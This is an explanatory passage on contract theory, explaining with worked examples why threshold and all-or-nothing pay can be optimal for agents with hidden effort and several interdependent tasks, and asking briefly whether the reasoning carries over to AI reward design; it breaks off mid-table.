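# Threshold Pay for Agents with Several Interdependent Tasks

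## Hidden effort, several tasks and the shapes of pay

Under threshold pay, a worker earns nothing, or only a guaranteed minimum, until measured performance reaches a set level. Examples include a sales bonus that starts at quota and a promotion that requires staff to meet a set standard. Economists study such schemes in contract theory, which deals with how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, when the two want different things. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. In some models of an agent with several tasks, the best contract pays nothing until every task has succeeded. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to reward a system in training for a half-finished job.

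The problem arises because effort is hidden. Suppose a maintenance company sends a technician to repair a lift and document the repair, so that the next technician knows which parts are new. The company can later check whether the lift runs and read the log, but it cannot see how carefully the technician worked. It cannot reliably infer this from the results either, since a careless repair sometimes holds and a careful one sometimes fails. Pay can therefore depend only on outcomes. Accordingly, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) defines a contract as a list of payments, one for each outcome the principal (here, the company) can observe.

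### Two constraints, a pay floor and rent

The example starts with the repair alone. Careful work costs the technician £20 worth of effort, and the lift keeps running with probability 0.9 after careful work and 0.5 after careless work. The contract must make the technician at least as well off working carefully as working carelessly (the incentive constraint), and at least as well off accepting the contract as leaving (the participation constraint). For simplicity, we assume the technician's next-best option is worth nothing.

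A bonus of *b* for a running lift gives the technician 0.9*b* − 20 on average from careful work and 0.5*b* from careless work. Careful work is worth choosing only if *b* is at least £50. At £50 the company pays £45 on average for effort that costs £20. The extra £25 is rent, which is expected pay above what would cover the effort and the next-best option.

If the company could impose fines, it could eliminate the rent by paying the technician £25 when the lift runs and charging £25 when it fails. The gap between success and failure would still be £50, so careful work would remain worthwhile, but expected pay would drop to exactly £20. A pay floor, which economists call limited liability, rules this out. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) gives the everyday example of a legal minimum wage, which the employer owes regardless of performance.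 *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more elaborate model, where both constraints bind without the floor but only the incentive constraint binds with it. Under a floor, the principal's problem is largely to choose a shape of pay that buys effort with as little rent as possible.

Risk aversion is a separate complication. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain £45 to a gamble that averages £45, so the principal has to pay extra for every bit of uncertainty in the contract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the Nobel prize of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, expresses the agent's utility as expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus ½*r* times the variance of pay, where *r* measures risk aversion. If *r* is zero and the agent has money, hidden effort does no harm. The technician buys the maintenance business for a fixed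 fee and keeps everything it earns, and so has every reason to work well. Either risk aversion or a lack of funds spoils this solution, and *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) treats the two as playing similar roles because each makes the principal better able than the agent to bear risk. But risk aversion favours pay that varies little, whereas a risk-neutral agent protected by a pay floor has no objection to a contract that pays only for one good result.

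### Four shapes of pay

Suppose an inspector scores both the repair and the log out of 10. Four schemes all pay £90 when both scores are 9 but differ in what they pay for lower scores. Linear pay gives £5 for every point on either task. Separate bonuses give £45 for each task that scores at least 8. The index threshold gives £90 if twice the repair score plus the log score reaches 22. All-or-nothing pay gives £90 only if both tasks score at least 8.

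| Repair score, log score | Linear pay | Separate bonuses | Index threshold | All-or-nothing pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | £40 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 9, 4 | £65 | £45 | £90 | £0 |
| 4, 9 | £65 | £45 | £0 | £0 |
| 9, 9 | £90 | £90 | £90 | £90 |

Raising the log from 4 to 9 earns the technician £25 under linear pay and £45 under separate bonuses, whatever happened to the repair. These two schemes are closely related, since *The Complexity of Contracts* describes linear pay as a special case of separable pay, in which each item has its own price and the prices are added up. The other two schemes base pay on both tasks jointly. Under this index threshold, a better log earns nothing in either case, because a score of 9 on the repair is already enough and a score of 4 is too low for any log to make up the difference. Under all-or-nothing pay, the better log earns £90 after a good repair and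 nothing after a bad one. Each task therefore gives the technician a reason to do the other, but a technician who already knows the repair has failed has no financial reason to write the log.

With a single measure, the index threshold and all-or-nothing pay are the same contract, which pays a fixed prize if the measure is above a threshold. *Midterm Review* (2026) shows that in its setting, where the agent either works or shirks and pay is capped, the principal loses nothing by considering only such contracts.

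### How tasks depend on one another

Tasks can be interdependent in the agent's cost, in the principal's value or in the measurements, and it is easy to run these together.

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard cost-based definitions. Tasks are substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. If every hour a technician spends on the lift makes each extra page of the log harder to write, the tasks are substitutes. If taking notes while tracing the fault makes the fault easier to find, they are complements. Saylor Academy's textbook explains that a stronger incentive on one task raises effort on its complements and lowers effort on its substitutes.

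The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences takes a real example from Margaret Slade's 1996 study of petrol stations. An operator who also repairs cars may neglect petrol sales for repairs, whereas a convenience store brings in drivers who then fill up. The theory predicts that oil companies will tie pay more closely to petrol sales at stations that repair cars than at those with convenience stores, and Slade found that they did.

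Value is different because it concerns what the principal gets from the tasks together. *The O ring theory*, named after the part that caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, gives the example of a car with defective brakes, which is at best useless however good the rest of it is. If a building may not run its lift without a complete log, repair and log are complements for the company in this sense.

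Measurements can be linked even when costs and values are not. One harsh inspector may mark down both the repair and the log. If both tasks deserve to pass and each does so with probability 0.9, both pass with probability 0.81 when the errors are independent and 0.9 when the same error always affects both. In an extreme case, a single measure covers all tasks, as in *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012), where two tasks produce one aggregate result and the principal cannot tell which of them went wrong. The pay floor can also link tasks. Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, found that putting several projects under one manager loosens the limited-liability constraint, which gives the principal a reason to combine jobs.

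Tasks may well be substitutes in the agent's cost and complements in the principal's value at the same time. The technician has limited hours and would rather do one job thoroughly than split the day, but a good log is of little use to the company if the lift is broken. MacDonald and Marx (2001) analysed this combination in *Adverse Specialization* and concluded that optimal pay must make the agent see the tasks as complements, by giving large rewards only for success on several dimensions. All-or-nothing pay applies this idea most strictly.

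### When the measurable task crowds out the other

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the best-known treatment of several tasks, reaches a milder conclusion. Holmstrom and Milgrom began with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests missed, in favour of basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to show when the opponents are right.

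In their model the agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, at a private cost *C*, and this produces a benefit *B* for the principal. The principal sees only noisy signals of the effort, and pay is a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of signal. Suppose task 1 (basic skills) has a signal and task 2 (higher-order thinking) has none. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay on task 1 is

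$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with its own effort. The denominator is the usual discount for risk, which grows with risk aversion *r* and with the variance σ₁² of the measurement error.

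The second task affects the rate through the numerator. Suppose measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and extra effort is worth 10 on task 1 and 8 on task 2. If the tasks do not interact, the best rate is 10, the full value of the work on task 1. If they are substitutes with *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = 0.5, the best rate falls to 6, because each unit of effort drawn to task 1 takes some from task 2. If they are complements with a ratio of −0.5, it rises to 14, because paying for task 1 is then the only way to encourage task 2. With strong enough substitution, the rate is negative, even though task 1 is useful and perfectly measured.

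Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and without these the job is worthless to the owner. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on total attention, and up to some limit the builder likes working. Under a fixed wage, the builder works up to that limit and is indifferent about how to divide the time, so the owner can ask for a sensible division. Any reward for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all attention into meeting the deadline. A penalty on punctuality shifts all attention away from the deadline and also reduces total work. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

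A fixed wage buys useful work only under the assumption that the builder will do some for no extra money. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that models with one task usually assume the opposite, that an unrewarded agent does not work. They note that this is harmless with one task but matters a great deal with several.

The evidence that performance pay diverts effort is stronger than the evidence for the proposed remedy, which is to link pay only weakly to performance on every task. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' review cites a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus raised output and lowered quality. In another study, teachers who earned bonuses for test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the test, with little sign of better teaching. In support of the remedy, the review cites a survey in which piece rates were common in jobs with narrow routines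 and fixed salaries were more frequent in jobs with varied duties. The Academy calls that support indirect, which seems right, since such jobs differ in many other ways.

### What linear pay leaves out

These comparisons are all between linear contracts. A linear contract cannot make the reward for the log depend on the state of the repair, as all-or-nothing pay does. Under this restriction, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that complementarity in the agent's cost changes the best rates of pay, while complementarity in production has no similar effect. In MacDonald and Marx's analysis, which allows other forms of pay, the principal's need for both tasks together is central.

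Holmstrom and Milgrom knew that the assumption looked arbitrary, and they defended it with their own work from 1987. If the agent adjusts effort continuously and can watch results accumulate, then under their assumptions about risk and noise the best contract is linear. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that an agent who faces a heavy punishment below some level will game the contract by watching the running total and staying above that level. This is a serious argument against thresholds, but the Academy adds that the 1987 model fails to explain why so many contracts have a pay floor. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* adds a floor to that framework and finds that the best strength of incentive rises over the life of the contract, reaching the Holmstrom–Milgrom level only at the end.

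In simpler settings with a pay floor, linear pay can do worse than the best contract. Dütting and colleagues give an example with one task and three possible outcomes, in which the best linear contract leaves the principal 3 and a contract that pays only for the top outcome leaves 3.5. They also report that optimal contracts can change sharply with small errors in the principal's beliefs, and that linear pay often gives the best guarantee to a principal who does not know everything the agent could do. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies such guarantees for several tasks under a pay floor. Economists have not agreed on which shape of pay is best.

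The first question is when threshold pay is the best contract for an agent with several interdependent tasks. The second is whether the same reasons apply to a learned agent, meaning an AI system trained on a reward signal. Reward takes the place of pay for a learned agent, but the agent has no savings to protect and no other employer to leave for.

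## Theory with one measure: why pay can be zero below a threshold

Threshold pay can be the best contract even for an agent with a single task and a single measure of success. Suppose output is worth £0, £10, £20 or £30. Effort costs the agent £3 and raises average output from £10 to £20, so the principal wants the agent to exert effort. Both parties are risk-neutral, pay cannot go below zero, and the agent's next-best option is worth nothing.

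| Output | Probability without effort | Probability with effort | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| £10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| £20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| £30 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the agent works, divided by its probability if the agent doesn't. An output of £30 has the highest ratio, four, so it is the strongest evidence of effort the principal can get.

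### Buying incentive where it is cheapest

A promise of £1 for an output of £30 costs the principal 40p on average when the agent works. The agent would collect only 10p on average by shirking, so the promise makes work 30p more attractive. Each pound of incentive therefore costs £1.33. The same promise for an output of £20 costs 30p and adds only 10p of incentive, so each pound of incentive costs £3. Promising £1 for an output of £10 or £0 would weaken the incentive to work, because those outputs are more likely if the agent shirks.

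The agent needs £3 of incentive to cover the cost of effort. The cheapest way to provide it is to pay a £10 bonus for an output of £30 and nothing for any other output.

| Contract | Average pay | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 for an output of £30 | £4.00 | £1.00 | £16.00 |
| £7.50 for £20 or more | £5.25 | £2.25 | £14.75 |
| £10 for £10 or more | £9.00 | £6.00 | £11.00 |
| 30% of output | £6.00 | £3.00 | £14.00 |

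The 30% share is expensive because much of the money goes to outputs that are weak evidence of effort. It pays £3 for an output of £10, which costs 60p on average and makes shirking more attractive. It also pays £6 for an output of £20, which costs £1.80 on average but adds only 60p of incentive.

A short argument shows that no contract can beat £4. Let *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₀(*x*) be the probabilities of result *x* with and without effort, *w*(*x*) the pay for that result, and *R* the highest likelihood ratio. The incentive to work is

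$$\sum_x \big(p_1(x)-p_0(x)\big)\,w(x)=\sum_x p_1(x)\,w(x)\left(1-\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\right)\le\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)\sum_x p_1(x)\,w(x)$$

The final sum is average pay. Since the incentive must be at least £3 and *R* is 4, average pay must be at least 3/0.75, or £4. Only a contract that puts all the pay on the result with the highest ratio reaches this minimum. The inequality depends on the pay floor, because it can fail if *w*(*x*) is negative for some result.

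### Bonus contracts in general

Economists generalized this result in the 1990s. Park (1995), in *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability*, studied performance bonuses when a pay floor prevents the principal from renting the business to the agent. Kim (1997), in *Limited Liability and Bonus Contracts*, derived the exact condition under which a contract can respect the floor and still achieve the first-best, the outcome the principal could get if effort were visible. Kim also concluded that a bonus is the most efficient form of contract.

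Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, showed that bonus contracts remain optimal when the first-best is out of reach. Their agent can choose any effort level *a*, at a cost *C*(*a*), and the principal can impose a fine of up to *L*. The relevant ratio is then the proportional rise in a result's probability from a little more effort. Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, interprets this ratio as the marginal reward per unit of pay. If *h*(*a*) is the probability of the result with the highest ratio, the bonus for that result is *C*′(*a*)/*h*′(*a*), and the contract costs on average

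$$\max\left\{C(a),\ \frac{C'(a)\,h(a)}{h'(a)}-L\right\}$$

The agent earns a rent only when the second term is larger, which is when the limit on fines binds. The result also means that most of the principal's information is of no use in setting pay. In the example, a principal who could see only whether output reached £30 would do as well as one who saw the exact figure.

Rent grows with the effort the principal asks for, so the principal usually asks for less than the efficient amount, as *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* explains. In one of Jiang's examples, the efficient effort is about 0.82, but the best contract, a bonus, induces only 0.67.

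Much of this literature relies on the first-order approach, a shortcut that checks only that the agent cannot gain from a small change in effort. Jiang shows that this shortcut can wrongly favour linear pay. In one example, output is effort plus a random amount that is never negative and averages 1. Effort of *a* costs the agent *a*²/2, and the agent's next-best option is worth 1. With a bonus of 1.5 for output of at least 1, the agent chooses an effort of exactly 1 and the principal keeps 0.5. The best linear contract gives the agent 73% of output and leaves the principal 0.464. Yet the shortcut rules out every bonus contract here, because it requires a smooth peak in the agent's payoff and the agent's best choice is at a kink, where effort is just enough to guarantee the bonus.

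### How high the threshold can go

Raising a threshold makes the bonus less likely but may require a larger one. Kirkegaard (2022) proved in *Endogenous Criteria for Success* that average pay still falls if the likelihood ratio rises with performance and the agent chooses the same effort. In the example, moving the threshold from £20 to £30 raises the bonus from £7.50 to £10 but reduces average pay from £5.25 to £4. Taken literally, this means the principal should keep raising the threshold as long as higher performance is possible.

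Kirkegaard considers two limits on this. One is the principal's budget, since a bonus paid only for a rare result must be very large. If the principal can pay at most £8 for any result, the best contract pays £8 for an output of £30 and £6 for an output of £20, at an average cost of £5. With a very fine scale of results, the same reasoning leads to a fixed prize for any result above a threshold, which *Midterm Review* found sufficient when pay is capped.

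If the threshold is far above what ordinary effort achieves, the agent may also prefer doing nothing to the effort the principal wants, even though small changes from that effort would not benefit the agent. This risk limits how high the principal can set the threshold. Under certain conditions, the principal then asks for more than the efficient effort, rather than less, as is usual, because a harder-working agent can face a higher threshold. The models therefore differ more on how much effort pay should induce than on the shape of pay.

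### When pay may not jump

A large bonus for the top result can create bad incentives for both parties. Suppose effort costs £4 instead of £3. The bonus for an output of £30 must then be £13.33, which leaves the principal £16.67. That is less than the £20 it keeps when output is £20 and the agent earns nothing, so the principal would gain by destroying some output. An agent with an output of £20 could also borrow £10, report £30 and collect the bonus.

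Innes (1990) ruled out such contracts by requiring that the amount the principal keeps never fall as output rises. Pay can then rise by at most £1 for each extra £1 of output. He showed that if the likelihood ratio rises with output, the best contract pays nothing up to some level of output and then gives the agent every extra pound. *The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) and *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) both restate this result.

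Once the limit binds, an extra £1 of pay for one result requires extra pay for higher results too. In the example, each pound of incentive costs £1.33 if the principal raises pay for every output of at least £30, £1.75 for every output of at least £20, and £3 for every output of at least £10. The principal therefore first raises pay by the full £10 between outputs of £20 and £30, which provides £3 of incentive. A rise of £2.50 between £10 and £20 provides the remaining £1. The agent earns nothing for an output of £0 or £10, £2.50 for £20 and £12.50 for £30.

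This contract costs £5.75 on average, compared with £5.33 for the forbidden bonus and £8 for a 40% share. Economists call it a debt contract because it works as if the agent owed the principal £17.50. The principal takes all the output up to that amount and the agent keeps the rest. When effort costs only £3, the £10 bonus just satisfies Innes's limit, and the two kinds of contract are the same.

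Poblete and Spulber found that the shape of the best contract depends on the output level at which a steeper rise in pay adds the most incentive for its cost. If that level is high, debt is best. If it is low, which can happen when effort matters most in bad conditions, the best contract is a capped bonus, under which the agent keeps every pound up to a limit and nothing beyond it. If all levels are equally good, linear pay is optimal, as are many other contracts. Poblete and Spulber expect the first case to be the most common because many standard models of production and probability have the necessary property. Their argument about models is reasonable, but it provides little evidence of how often real jobs fit them.

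### One contract for agents who differ

The models so far assume that the principal knows how costly effort is to the agent and how much it achieves. Gottlieb and Moreira studied the case where only the agent knows these things. One might expect the principal to offer a menu of contracts and let each agent choose a suitable one.

Suppose effort costs some agents £2 and others £3. A bonus of £6.67 for an output of £30 is enough to motivate the first group, but the second needs £10. If the principal offers both bonuses, everyone takes the £10, so the menu has the same effect as offering the £10 bonus alone. The principal therefore has to choose one bonus for everyone, and may prefer the smaller one if few agents need the larger.

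Gottlieb and Moreira proved that a single contract is also best in a much wider range of cases, including those where agents differ in how much their effort achieves. Their main condition is that effort changes the probabilities of the results in the same proportions for every agent. In the example, effort changes the four probabilities by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. An agent whose effort changed them by half as much would meet the condition, but one whose effort mainly turned outputs of £10 into £20 would not. The condition always holds when there are only two possible results.

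Unless there are ties, the single contract pays for only one result. If Innes's limit applies and the likelihood ratio rises with output, the contract is a debt contract instead. Gottlieb and Moreira acknowledge that their condition is strong but show that a single contract usually remains optimal if the condition fails only slightly.

### Without the pay floor

An agent with money can buy the whole output in advance, like the technician who buys the maintenance business. The price here is £17. On average, an agent who works breaks even after the same £3 cost of effort, and one who shirks loses £7. The principal gets £17, which is £1 more than under the best contract with a floor.

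The threshold has no advantage here, because other contracts also give the principal £17. The principal could charge £1 for the job and pay the £10 bonus, or charge £3 and pay the 30% share. Harris and Raviv (1979) stated more generally that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's action brings no gain.

Few agents can afford to buy the whole output, as Jiang notes, but even modest savings change the comparison. An agent with £1 can afford the charge that removes all rent from the bonus contract, but the 30% share requires a charge of £3. The bonus's advantage over the share is therefore greatest when the agent has little money, and it disappears once the agent can put up £3. A good alternative job can also remove this advantage. If the agent could gain £3 elsewhere after the cost of effort, the principal would have to match that under any contract. The share would then cost £6, the same as the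 £10 bonus plus a fixed wage of £2.

### With a risk-averse agent

For a risk-averse agent, each extra pound adds less satisfaction than the one before. Paying a first pound for an output of £20 may therefore motivate the agent more cheaply than paying a tenth pound for an output of £30, even though the lower output is weaker evidence of effort.

Suppose the agent's satisfaction from pay is the square root of the amount paid, and effort is burdensome enough that a bonus paid only for an output of £30 would again have to be £10. The cheapest contract now pays about £1.50 for an output of £20 and £7.60 for £30, and costs £3.48 on average instead of £4. Because the agent is risk-averse, pay rises more gradually instead of in a single jump, but in this example outputs of £0 and £10 still earn nothing.

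Poblete and Spulber cite similar work by Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), who found that limits on pay can lead to option-like contracts for risk-averse agents, with pay that is zero up to some level and then rises. Gottlieb and Moreira's case for a single contract is less robust to risk aversion, since their proof requires risk neutrality. A contract with weaker incentives insures a risk-averse agent, so removing it from the menu can be costly.

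### When a better result is weaker evidence

A threshold on output makes sense only if higher output is stronger evidence of effort. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Without it, the agent may earn less for a better result.

Suppose an output of £30 comes only from a lucky order, which has a probability of 0.2 whether or not the agent works. Effort raises the probability of £20 from 0.1 to 0.5 and makes the lower outputs less likely, as before. The likelihood ratio is now 5 at £20 and 1 at £30. The cheapest contract pays £7.50 for an output of exactly £20 and nothing for £30, at an average cost of £3.75. An agent who got the lucky order would want to hide £10 of the output. If the principal prevents this by never letting pay fall as output rises, the cheapest contract pays £7.50 for £20 or more, at an average cost of £5.25.

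The single contract also fails in an example by Gottlieb and Moreira with the same feature. There are three possible outputs and two kinds of agent. Effort makes the middle output most likely for one kind and the top output most likely for the other. The best menu contains two contracts, and each pays only for the output its intended agent is most likely to produce by working, so an agent of the first kind earns nothing for the top output.

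Demougin and Fluet's argument for a bonus holds even if results have no natural order. The principal rewards whichever result is the strongest evidence of effort, and which result that is may depend on how much effort the principal wants. If one signal responds strongly when effort is low and another when it is high, a principal who wants more effort should reward a different signal.

The argument also covers several checks on the same piece of work. Demougin and Fluet consider independent checks, each more likely to be passed if the agent works harder. Even if the checks differ, passing all of them is stronger evidence of effort than any other combination of results. Under their conditions, an agent who fails only one check therefore earns no more than an agent who fails them all.

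In the earlier lift example, careful work costs the technician £20 and raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose the company has two independent checks with these probabilities. Paying a careful technician £25 for each pass costs the company £45 on average, the same as a single check with a £50 bonus. Paying £35.71 only for passing both costs £28.93 on average. The second check therefore saves money only if the company bases pay on the two results together. The careful technician still earns the bonus 81% of the time, and Demougin and Fluet note that an all-or-nothing test need not mean frequent punishment. Both checks measure one kind of effort, whereas a technician with two separate tasks can also choose to neglect one of them.

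## Theory with interdependent tasks: why partial success may earn nothing

An agent with two tasks can shirk on both or work on one and neglect the other. Suppose each task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works on it and 0.4 otherwise, and the two results are independent. Work costs the agent £1 per task. As before, both parties are risk-neutral, pay cannot be negative and the agent's next-best option is worth nothing. The principal wants effort on both tasks.

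| The agent works on | Two successes | Exactly one success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| both tasks | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| one task | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| neither task | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

With separate bonuses, each task needs a bonus of £2.50, because effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and must raise the agent's expected pay by at least £1. The principal pays £4.00 on average for effort that costs the agent £2, so the agent's rent is £2.

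Now suppose the principal pays a single bonus, only if both tasks succeed. A bonus of £3.13 would be enough to stop the agent from neglecting one task. But an agent who neglects both saves £2 and still has a 16% chance of the bonus, so the bonus must rise to £4.17 to prevent this. Average pay is then £2.67, a third less than under separate bonuses, and the agent's rent falls to 67p.

Paying something for a single success would make this contract more expensive. Suppose the principal adds £1 for exactly one success. An agent who works on both tasks collects it with probability 0.32, while an agent who works on neither collects it with probability 0.48. The partial payment rewards idleness more than work, so the main bonus has to rise to £4.50. Average pay increases from £2.67 to £3.20.

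If luck played a smaller part, a single success could indicate effort. But two successes would be stronger evidence, so by the likelihood-ratio argument the cheapest contract would still pay only for two.

These figures assume that the agent chooses both efforts before seeing either result. If the agent instead does the tasks in turn and sees the first result at once, they will neglect the second task whenever the first fails. They could also neglect the first task and work on the second only if the first happens to succeed. To prevent neglect of the first task, the bonus must rise to £4.38, which costs £2.80 on average. That is still less than £4.00, but the agent puts in less effort.

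### When the tasks compete for effort

So far only the pay floor links the two tasks. Now suppose they are substitutes in the agent's cost, so either task alone costs £1 but doing both costs £3.

Separate bonuses become expensive. An agent who has already decided to do one task needs another £2 to take on the second, so each bonus must be £5. The principal cannot pay the higher rate only for the second task, since either task could be the second, and average pay reaches £8.00. Under all-or-nothing pay, a bonus of £6.25 is enough, and average pay is £4.00. At this bonus, the agent is as tempted to neglect both tasks as to neglect one.

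| Cost to the agent of doing both tasks | Average pay, separate bonuses | Average pay, all-or-nothing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.50 (complements) | £3.00 | £2.00 | 33% |
| £2.00 (unrelated) | £4.00 | £2.67 | 33% |
| £2.50 (substitutes) | £6.00 | £3.33 | 44% |
| £3.00 (substitutes) | £8.00 | £4.00 | 50% |
| £4.00 (substitutes) | £12.00 | £6.00 | 50% |

The pay floor alone therefore favours all-or-nothing pay, even for unrelated tasks. Interdependence increases the saving if the tasks are substitutes. If they are complements in the agent's cost, the saving in this example is still a third, but smaller in pounds because there is less effort to pay for.

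Without the floor, the schemes cost the same, as they do with a single measure. When the tasks are unrelated, the principal can charge the agent £2 for the job and pay the separate bonuses, or charge 67p and pay the all-or-nothing bonus. Either way, the agent receives £2 on average after the charge, which equals the cost of effort. When doing both tasks costs £3, the charges are £5 and £1. All-or-nothing pay then only reduces what the agent has to pay up front.

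Substitution between tasks does not by itself produce a threshold. Capponi and Frei (2015), in *Dynamic Contracting*, studied an agent who divides resources between raising output and preventing accidents. Their main case treats the two as substitutes, and the principal can charge the agent for accidents. The best contract, which has no threshold, shares output with the agent at a constant rate and charges proportionally less for large accidents than for small ones. If the agent is risk-neutral, the charge is proportional to the damage.

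### Making the agent want to do both

The substitutes case becomes the one MacDonald and Marx analysed if the principal needs both tasks to succeed. Suppose two successes are worth £10 to the principal and anything less is worth nothing. Doing both tasks costs the agent £3, as above.

| What the principal buys | Average value | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | £1.60 | £0 | £1.60 |
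| Effort on one task | £3.20 | £2.00 | £1.20 |
| Effort on both, separate bonuses | £6.40 | £8.00 | −£1.60 |
| Effort on both, all-or-nothing pay | £6.40 | £4.00 | £2.40 |

A principal who could offer only a separate bonus for each task would offer none. Paying for effort on just one task isn't worthwhile either, because the other task will probably fail. The job is worth paying for only if the pay is all-or-nothing. The value of the results determines which efforts the principal wants, while the agent's costs and the probabilities of success determine the cheapest way to get them.

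The example also shows how all-or-nothing pay pushes the agent towards treating the tasks as complements, as MacDonald and Marx's result requires. Under separate bonuses of £5, effort on a task raises the agent's average pay by £2 whatever happens on the other task. Since the first task costs £1 and the second costs £2, the agent gains less from the second. Under an all-or-nothing bonus of £6.25, effort on a task raises average pay by £1 if the agent neglects the other task and by £2 if the agent works on it. The extra £1 exactly offsets the rise in cost, and with a slightly larger bonus the agent would gain more from the second task than from the first.

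This remedy keeps incentives strong, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weak incentives when tasks are substitutes. However, the remedy requires a usable measure of both tasks.

MacDonald and Marx also found that the best pay is typically nonmonotone, meaning that it can fall as results improve, so an agent with one success may earn less than an agent with none. This does not happen in the example so far, because an agent who works on both tasks almost never fails at both. It can happen if an agent who specialises becomes very good at the chosen task.

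Suppose the agent has three options. Dividing effort between the two tasks gives each a 0.6 chance of success and costs £1.60. Concentrating on one task gives it a 0.9 chance and the other a 0.3 chance, and costs £0.70. Doing nothing leaves each task with a 0.2 chance.

| The agent | Two successes | Exactly one success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| divides effort | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| concentrates on one task | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
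| does nothing | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

A specialist's most likely outcome is exactly one success. An agent who divides effort is more than twice as likely as a specialist to fail both tasks, so failing both is good evidence that the agent did not specialise, but it is also the usual result for an idle agent.

If the principal pays only for two successes, the bonus has to be £10 and costs £3.60 on average. A cheaper contract pays £8 for two successes, £2 for none and nothing for exactly one, at an average cost of £3.20. The £2 payment discourages specialisation but is too small to make idleness worthwhile. The agent still earns a large reward only by succeeding at both tasks, as in MacDonald and Marx's result.

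Such a contract would be hard to use, because an agent with one success could gain £2 by spoiling it, and few employers would want to explain why they paid more for a worse result. If the principal rules out pay that falls as results improve, the best remaining contract in this example is the £10 all-or-nothing bonus. All-or-nothing pay can therefore be a practical second choice when the theoretically best contract is nonmonotone.

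Other schemes can also make an agent treat substitute tasks as complements. *Incentives in Common Agency* studies an agent whose several principals disagree about how the agent should divide effort. It proposes contingent monitoring and finds that the agent will treat the tasks as complements if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as wealth rises.

### One job or several

If all-or-nothing pay saves money, the principal has a reason to give several tasks to the same agent. Laux identified this saving. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014) describes Laux's model as one in which the tasks are independent, each has its own measure, the agent either works or shirks on each, and every task adds the same amount to the cost of effort. In that model, the best contract pays a bonus only if the agent succeeds at every task.

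The two-task example with unrelated tasks fits this description. Two agents with one task each would each need a £2.50 bonus, and together they would cost the principal £4.00 on average. One agent with both tasks costs £2.67, because under all-or-nothing pay neglecting either task puts all of the agent's prospective rent at risk. The saving grows with the number of tasks.

| Number of tasks | Average pay, separate bonuses | All-or-nothing bonus | Chance that a hard-working agent earns it | Average pay, all-or-nothing | Rent, all-or-nothing |
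|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.00 | £2.50 | 80% | £2.00 | £1.00 |
| 2 | £4.00 | £4.17 | 64% | £2.67 | £0.67 |
| 3 | £6.00 | £6.70 | 51% | £3.43 | £0.43 |
| 4 | £8.00 | £10.42 | 41% | £4.27 | £0.27 |
| 10 | £20.00 | £93.22 | 11% | £10.01 | £0.01 |

With ten tasks, the agent earns almost no rent, and the principal does nearly as well as if effort were visible. But an agent who works on all ten tasks goes unpaid almost nine times out of ten and otherwise receives £93. A risk-averse agent would demand much more to accept this gamble, and many employers could not credibly promise so large a bonus. The table shows how much of the theoretical saving depends on a risk-neutral agent and an uncapped bonus.

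Laux also found that managers may end up overloaded, exerting more effort than is efficient. Suppose success on the second task is worth only £2 to the principal. Effort on it adds 80p of value on average and costs the agent £1, so the effort is wasteful. But adding the task to the contract raises average pay by only 67p, because the agent gives up some of the rent from the first task. The principal therefore gains 13p on average by adding it.

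Balmaceda asked when a principal who sees only whether the whole project succeeded should give all the tasks to one agent. Tasks here are complements if effort on one makes effort on the other more productive, and substitutes if it makes that effort less productive. The interdependence is in production, since the agent's cost per task stays the same. Suppose there are two tasks, effort on each costs £1, and the project succeeds with the following probabilities.

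| | Effort on neither | Effort on one | Effort on both | Average pay for effort on both, one agent | Average pay for effort on both, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
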